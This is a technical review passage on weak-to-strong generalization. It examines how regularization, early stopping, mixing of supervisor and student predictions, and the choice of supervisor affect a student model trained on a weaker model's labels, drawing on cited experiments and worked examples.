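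Defenders of capacity can still reply that, in practice, models acquire better biases by getting larger. Adding units changes the kernel of a random-feature network, and a large pretrained model may have learned features that a small one couldn't. Dong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that stronger pretrained models tend to need fewer dimensions for a given task, the property Wu and colleagues identify with strength. The calculations with a fixed k† leave out this effect. If a larger model has a lower k† as well as a slower decay, it may well be the better student. Comparing pretrained models of different sizes therefore can't show whether size or better features caused the gain, unless the experiment also measures the features.

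## Does the mechanism appear on real data, and can it be tuned without true labels?

To isolate the effect of regularization, an experiment must keep both models and their features fixed and change only a penalty or a training time. Many experiments on pretrained networks compare different models instead, so even when their results agree with the linear theory, they don't show that regularization caused the student's gain.

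### Stopping a language model early

Burns and colleagues found evidence that early stopping helps in their 2023 experiments. On reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping each run when accuracy on true labels peaked raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and about 15 points on the language tasks.

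This comparison isolates training time fairly well, because the supervisor, the student and the data stay the same throughout a run. The improvement is probably a little smaller than it looks, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, since the largest students typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks without it.

The same rise and fall occurs in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, where a student that learns its own features loses its early advantage if it trains until it matches every label. The language-model study that Zeinalpour and Najafi cite also fits this pattern, since the student's gain shrank towards zero as it was given more supervisor-labeled examples. But if a student uses each example once, more examples also mean longer training, so the effect of more data is hard to separate from the effect of longer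 training.

### Same features and same penalty

Dang and colleagues come closer to the linear theory with experiments on image classification. The supervisor and student are both linear classifiers with the same ridge penalty, and both use the same features from a frozen ResNet-34 network. The supervisor trains on images with partly wrong labels, and the student trains on the probabilities that the supervisor assigns to fresh images.

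One set of experiments uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. The supervisor gets 5,000 images and the student 15,000. With 40% of the supervisor's labels replaced by random wrong ones, the accuracies on new images are:

| Penalty of both models | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.001 | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| 0.03 | 52.7% | 52.6% |
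| 0.1 | 54.2% | 39.9% |
| 1 | 31.7% | 2.3% |

The student gains when the penalty is small and loses when it is large. At a penalty of 0.1, which is best for the supervisor, the second round of shrinkage lowers the student's score by 14 points. At a penalty of 1, the student does little better than guessing.

The experiments cover 12 combinations of dataset and label corruption, and this pattern appears in all of them. The student always gains at the smallest penalty, and it always loses at the supervisor's best penalty and at every larger one. Its gain also grows with the amount of corruption. With a penalty of 0.01, the gains in percentage points are:

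| Dataset | 20% wrong labels | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| Caltech-256 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, random errors | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, confusions between similar categories | 3.3 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

The linear theory predicts this too. Noisier labels call for a larger penalty, so a supervisor that keeps the same penalty becomes more under-regularized.

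The student mostly compensates for a badly chosen penalty in the supervisor. When each model uses its own best penalty, the student's accuracy is within 1.5 points of the supervisor's in all 12 cases, slightly higher in eight and slightly lower in four. These differences may be due to chance, since an accuracy of 70% on the 2,000 test images of Caltech-101 has a standard error of about one point.

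Since both models use the same features, a better feature map can't explain these gains. It is less clear from the experiments which kind of regularization matters. Each row of the first table changes both penalties at once, and the student gets three times as many images as its supervisor. Both models train for 200 passes through their data, but the student's initial step size is 50 times as large. The supervisor may therefore have stopped further from convergence, which would regularize it beyond the effect of its penalty.

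Ridge regression avoids this last problem because its solution is exact. Dang and colleagues fitted ridge models to the public Blog Feedback dataset, using 280 features, 2,619 labeled examples for the supervisor and 5,240 fresh inputs for the student. The two models again had equal penalties. When the supervisor was over-regularized, the student did worse, as Moniri and Hassani's formula predicts for isotropic inputs.

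### Comparing different pretrained networks

Other experiments keep the penalty fixed and vary the features. Dong and colleagues used UTKFace, which contains 23,708 photographs of faces labeled with ages from 0 to 116. Their student was a linear model on features from CLIP ViT-B/32, a pretrained image network. It learned from five supervisors in turn, each based on a different network in the ResNet family, with 18 to 152 layers. Every model had a ridge penalty of 0.000001, so differences between the supervisors reflect their features.

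The PGR tended to be higher when the student had a lower intrinsic dimension than its supervisor, as the theory of variance reduction predicts. Intrinsic dimension here is the number of directions needed to keep 99% of the features' variance. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only five supervisors and they also differed in accuracy.

The PGR also tended to be higher when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of the supervisor's dimension. This result is weaker than it looks. Two networks have different lists of features, so their directions can't be compared directly. Dong and colleagues therefore map one list to the other with a random matrix. If this matrix is independent of the features, the estimated overlap is on average

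d_s · d_t / (the larger of the two networks' feature counts)

whatever the two models have in common. For a fixed student, the overlap as a share of the supervisor's dimension then depends on average only on the feature counts. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 all output 2,048 features, so their expected shares are identical. The measurement can't show whether a student benefits from not sharing its supervisor's features.

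A better test added random noise to the age labels and kept the networks and penalties the same. The PGR rose with the noise, which supports the claim that these students gain by removing variance. The PGR fell when the supervisor had more true labels, which leave less variance to remove.

Wu and colleagues used the same dataset and the same kind of student to look for spectral filtering directly. A ResNet-18 supervisor learned from 1,000 true labels with a penalty of 0.000001. The student then trained for five passes over 20,000 photographs labeled by the supervisor. The student's coefficients concentrated in a few of the 768 directions, which they interpret as a sign that the task has a low intrinsic dimension.

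However, gradient descent learns high-variance directions first whatever the target is, so a short training run would concentrate the coefficients in this way even if the task needed hundreds of directions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering occurs, but not that it removes the supervisor's errors. The evidence that a student does best partway through training comes from the synthetic tests.

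They also trained linear classifiers on several pretrained networks, using AlexNet, an older image network, as the supervisor. The more accurate networks needed fewer directions to keep 90% of their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection. This fits the idea that a strong student represents the task compactly. But the networks also differ in architecture, size and pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effect of compactness from the effects of these differences.

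A stricter test for language models would use the same pretrained student and the same supervisor labels in every run, and vary only the student's weight decay (a penalty on large weights), training time or adapter size. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the rest of the network stays frozen.

### Why unlabeled data can't settle the choice

Every experiment above used true labels to identify the best penalty or stopping time, but these labels may be scarce or absent in weak-to-strong generalization. One alternative is to hold out some of the supervisor's labels and choose the setting that lets the student predict them best.

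But choosing the penalty by agreement with the supervisor's labels favors students that copy the supervisor. With plentiful inputs, the student that agrees most is always the one with no penalty, which gains nothing over the supervisor. When Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's labels to choose the stopping time on the language tasks, PGR was about 10 points lower than when they used true labels, and they achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

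No rule that uses only unlabeled inputs and the two models' predictions can always pick the more accurate model. Dang and colleagues prove this with two cases. In one, the supervisor's prediction is exactly the target, and in the other, the student's is. The inputs and both models' predictions are the same in both cases, so the rule must make the same choice in both and will be wrong in at least one.

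In the earlier example with two features, the supervisor has coefficients of 1 and 1. If the target's coefficients are 1 and 0, the student with λ_s = 0.1 removes two thirds of the supervisor's error. If the target's coefficients are also 1 and 1, the supervisor makes no error and the student can only add some. The supervisor's predictions are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell whether its second coefficient is noise.

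Choosing a penalty therefore requires information from outside these predictions, such as the noise level of the supervisor's labels, an assumption about the target, or a few true labels.

### Mixing the two predictions

With a few true labels, one can do more than choose between students. Dang and colleagues combine the predictions of the supervisor and the student:

mixture = (1 − w) · supervisor + w · student

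The weight w can be any number. The mixture is the supervisor at w = 0 and the student at w = 1. A weight above 1 moves past the student in the direction leading from the supervisor to the student, and a negative weight moves from the supervisor in the opposite direction.

Let R be the supervisor's error, C the average product of the two models' errors, and D the misfit. The mixture's error is then

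R − 2w·(R − C) + w²·D

This is lowest at w = (R − C)/D, where the improvement over the supervisor is (R − C)²/D. The mixture therefore outperforms the supervisor unless R equals C. It also never does worse than the student, since w = 1 gives the student alone.

In the earlier isotropic ridge example, the over-regularized supervisor with λ_t = 1 has an error of 0.455, and its student with the same penalty has an error of 0.645. The best weight on the student is −0.64, so the mixture is 1.64 times the supervisor's prediction minus 0.64 times the student's. The mixture's coefficients are 32% larger than the supervisor's, and its error is 0.421, so the student's prediction helps to correct the supervisor's even though the student is much worse.

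For the under-regularized supervisor with λ_t = 0.1, the student with the same penalty shrinks too little, and the best weight is 3.8. Using this weight lowers the error from the student's 0.532 to 0.445, as low as any ridge student of that supervisor could reach. The student's penalty doesn't matter in this example, because the weight compensates for it.

With isotropic inputs, Dang and colleagues prove that the best mixture outperforms the supervisor for any positive λ_s, unless λ_t is exactly at its tuned value. For other inputs, the result holds for almost every pair of penalties. A few special values of λ_t can rule out any improvement. For every other λ_t, only a limited number of λ_s values give no improvement, and there is at most one such value if the target's squared coefficients rise or fall steadily from low-variance to high-variance directions.

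The fresh inputs don't have to resemble the supervisor's training data and can even be isotropic random noise. If the supervisor's inputs were not isotropic, a mixture of this kind can usually improve even on a supervisor with the best ridge penalty.

These guarantees don't by themselves show that training a student is useful. In the isotropic example, mixing only rescales the supervisor's prediction, and one could choose the scale using true labels without training a student. A student adds more than rescaling when its filter varies across directions, because the mixture can then shrink some coefficients more than others.

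Giving the student more inputs can increase the best mixture's error. With isotropic inputs and equal penalties, this error is highest when the student has d/(1 + λ) inputs, which is about 333 for d = 400 and λ = 0.2. With almost no inputs, the student predicts nearly zero, and with unlimited inputs, it is a scaled-down copy of its supervisor. In both cases, mixing the two models can rescale all the supervisor's coefficients by about the same factor, but an intermediate number of inputs distorts the coefficients unevenly.

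### How many true labels does it take?

The best weight depends only on R, C and the student's error, and one can estimate each by averaging over a small labeled set that neither model trained on. Dang and colleagues call this the calibration set. Their proof requires the set to grow but puts no condition on its size relative to the number of dimensions, because one needs it to estimate only three averages, rather than hundreds of coefficients. One can also use the set to choose among a fixed list of student penalties. By the same reasoning, one could use it to choose among stopping times.

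Such a set can be small. In the isotropic example with λ_t = λ_s = 0.1 and normally distributed inputs and noise, a simple calculation shows that about 56 true labels are enough to make the expected difference between the two models' errors twice its standard error. This number is the same for 500 dimensions as for 5,000, whereas the supervisor was trained on two labels per dimension.

On Blog Feedback, the mixture with the best weight outperformed both the supervisor and the student. This was true whether the fresh inputs came from the same dataset or from isotropic random noise. These experiments used the ideal weight, but the image experiments estimated it from 500 or 1,000 calibration labels. For CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, the results were:

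| Penalty of both models | Supervisor | Student | Mixture | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48.0% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 54.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 54.2% | 39.9% | 56.1% | −20 |
| 1 | 31.7% | 2.3% | 40.3% | −20 |

As in the ridge example, the weights move the mixture beyond the student when both penalties are too small and away from the student when they are too large. In all 12 combinations of dataset and corruption, the mixture at its best penalty was more accurate than the supervisor at its own best penalty, by 1.0 to 5.7 points. Because the weight is estimated, the mixture was sometimes worse than the better of the two models, but never by more than 0.4 points.

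Part of this advantage may come from the calibration labels, which were all correct because only the supervisor's training labels were corrupted. For Caltech-101 with 60% corruption, the supervisor trained on about 600 correct labels and 900 wrong ones, and the calibration set added 500 correct ones. A fairer comparison would also give these labels to the supervisor. Many of the estimated weights were −20, the lowest value allowed, so a wider range might have given different results.

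In classification, mixing can also recover information that is lost when the student's predictions are turned into yes-or-no answers. Suppose the correct answer for a group of similar images is 1 (yes), but the supervisor answers 0 for some of them. A student that averages over similar images might predict 0.8 where the supervisor was right and 0.3 where it was wrong. With a cutoff of 0.5, the student gives the same answers as its supervisor. But a mixture with w = 2 gives 2 · 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 where the supervisor was right and 2 · 0.3 − 0 = 0.6 where it was wrong, so all the answers are now correct. With w = 3, the images that the supervisor got right would fall to 0.4, below the cutoff, so the weight still has to suit the data.

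Dang and colleagues prove a general version for logistic regression. When the supervisor's error rate is just below 50%, the student is no more accurate than its supervisor, but a suitable mixture approaches perfect accuracy. The proof assumes that all examples of the same class are equally similar and that examples of different classes have nothing in common. Real data meet these conditions only approximately.

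Mixing cannot restore information that the supervisor has lost. Someone who still had the supervisor's training labels could retrain the supervisor with a better penalty. In the isotropic example, this would reduce the error to 0.414, slightly below the best mixture's 0.421.

### Which supervisor should the student learn from?

The most accurate supervisor isn't always the best choice. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are unrelated features with variance 1, the target is x₁, and the student uses only x₁, with no penalty and plentiful inputs. A supervisor that predicts 0.5x₁ has an error of 0.25, and its student has the same error. A supervisor that predicts x₁ + 2x₂ has an error of 4, but its student learns the target perfectly because it can't represent x₂.

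Li and Cai show that this problem is general. When a student's predictions depend linearly on its labels, a supervisor's usefulness depends on its errors after the student has filtered them. In their example, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in both settings, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in directions the student can represent.

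Knowing the size of each supervisor's error and the average product of every pair of errors still isn't enough to tell whether the student will gain or lose. This matters for methods that combine several supervisors by giving more weight to the accurate ones, because they can almost ignore a supervisor whose large errors the student would have filtered out.

Unlabeled data can't resolve this either. In another example from Li and Cai, there are three unrelated inputs u, z and v, each with variance 1, and the student uses only u and z. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v and the other −2u + z − v. The target is either u/2 + v or the exact opposite, −u/2 − v. The errors are:

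| Target | First supervisor → its student | Second supervisor → its student |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 → 4.25 | 11.25 → 8.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 → 8.25 | 3.25 → 4.25 |

Each model's predictions are the same in every row of the table, so choosing between the two supervisors requires information about the target. The student with the largest gain also isn't the best one. In each row, the student that improves on its supervisor's squared error by 3 points still has almost twice the error of the student that does 1 point worse than its supervisor.

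Xue and colleagues nevertheless predicted, without labels for the task, which supervisors would produce good students. They did this by comparing each supervisor's internal features with the student's. For a given list of labels, the student's main features may be able to express a share that the supervisor's can't. Their measure is the largest this share can be for any possible list. A large value means the student could learn many of the errors caused by gaps in the supervisor's features.

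They tested it in three settings, each with a single student and many supervisors:

| Task | Student | Supervisors | What the student trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear model on fixed features |
| Moral judgments about short texts | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 embedding models | Linear model on fixed features |
| Science questions, product reviews and reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | The whole network |

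The measure correlated strongly with the student's error in all three settings and predicted it better than model size did. Among the smaller language models, the measure was still a good guide to which supervisor would produce the best student, but the number of internal activations was a poor one. In the molecule experiments, a smaller supervisor with more pretraining sometimes produced a better student than a larger one.

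This doesn't contradict the impossibility result. The measure uses the supervisors' internal features as well as their predictions, and the theory behind it assumes that each supervisor has learned what its main features allow. Li and Cai also find that knowing how the supervisors were trained can reduce or remove the need for true labels. A correlation across many supervisors can also be strong even if the measure ranks some pairs wrongly.

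The experiments provide good evidence that features matter, but they don't test regularization. Xue and colleagues combine the effects of penalties, early stopping and the training algorithm into a single constant, which they set as a hyperparameter. They also predict the student's error, not its gain over the supervisor. A supervisor with better features usually makes fewer errors, so the student's low error could be due to a good supervisor.

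A small number of true labels is enough to choose between supervisors when the features alone are not. Li and Cai prove that the number needed depends on how many comparisons between supervisors remain unresolved, which is at most the number of supervisors minus one, and not on how many features the student has. With two supervisors, only one number has to be estimated, even if the student is a very large network with a linear model on top.
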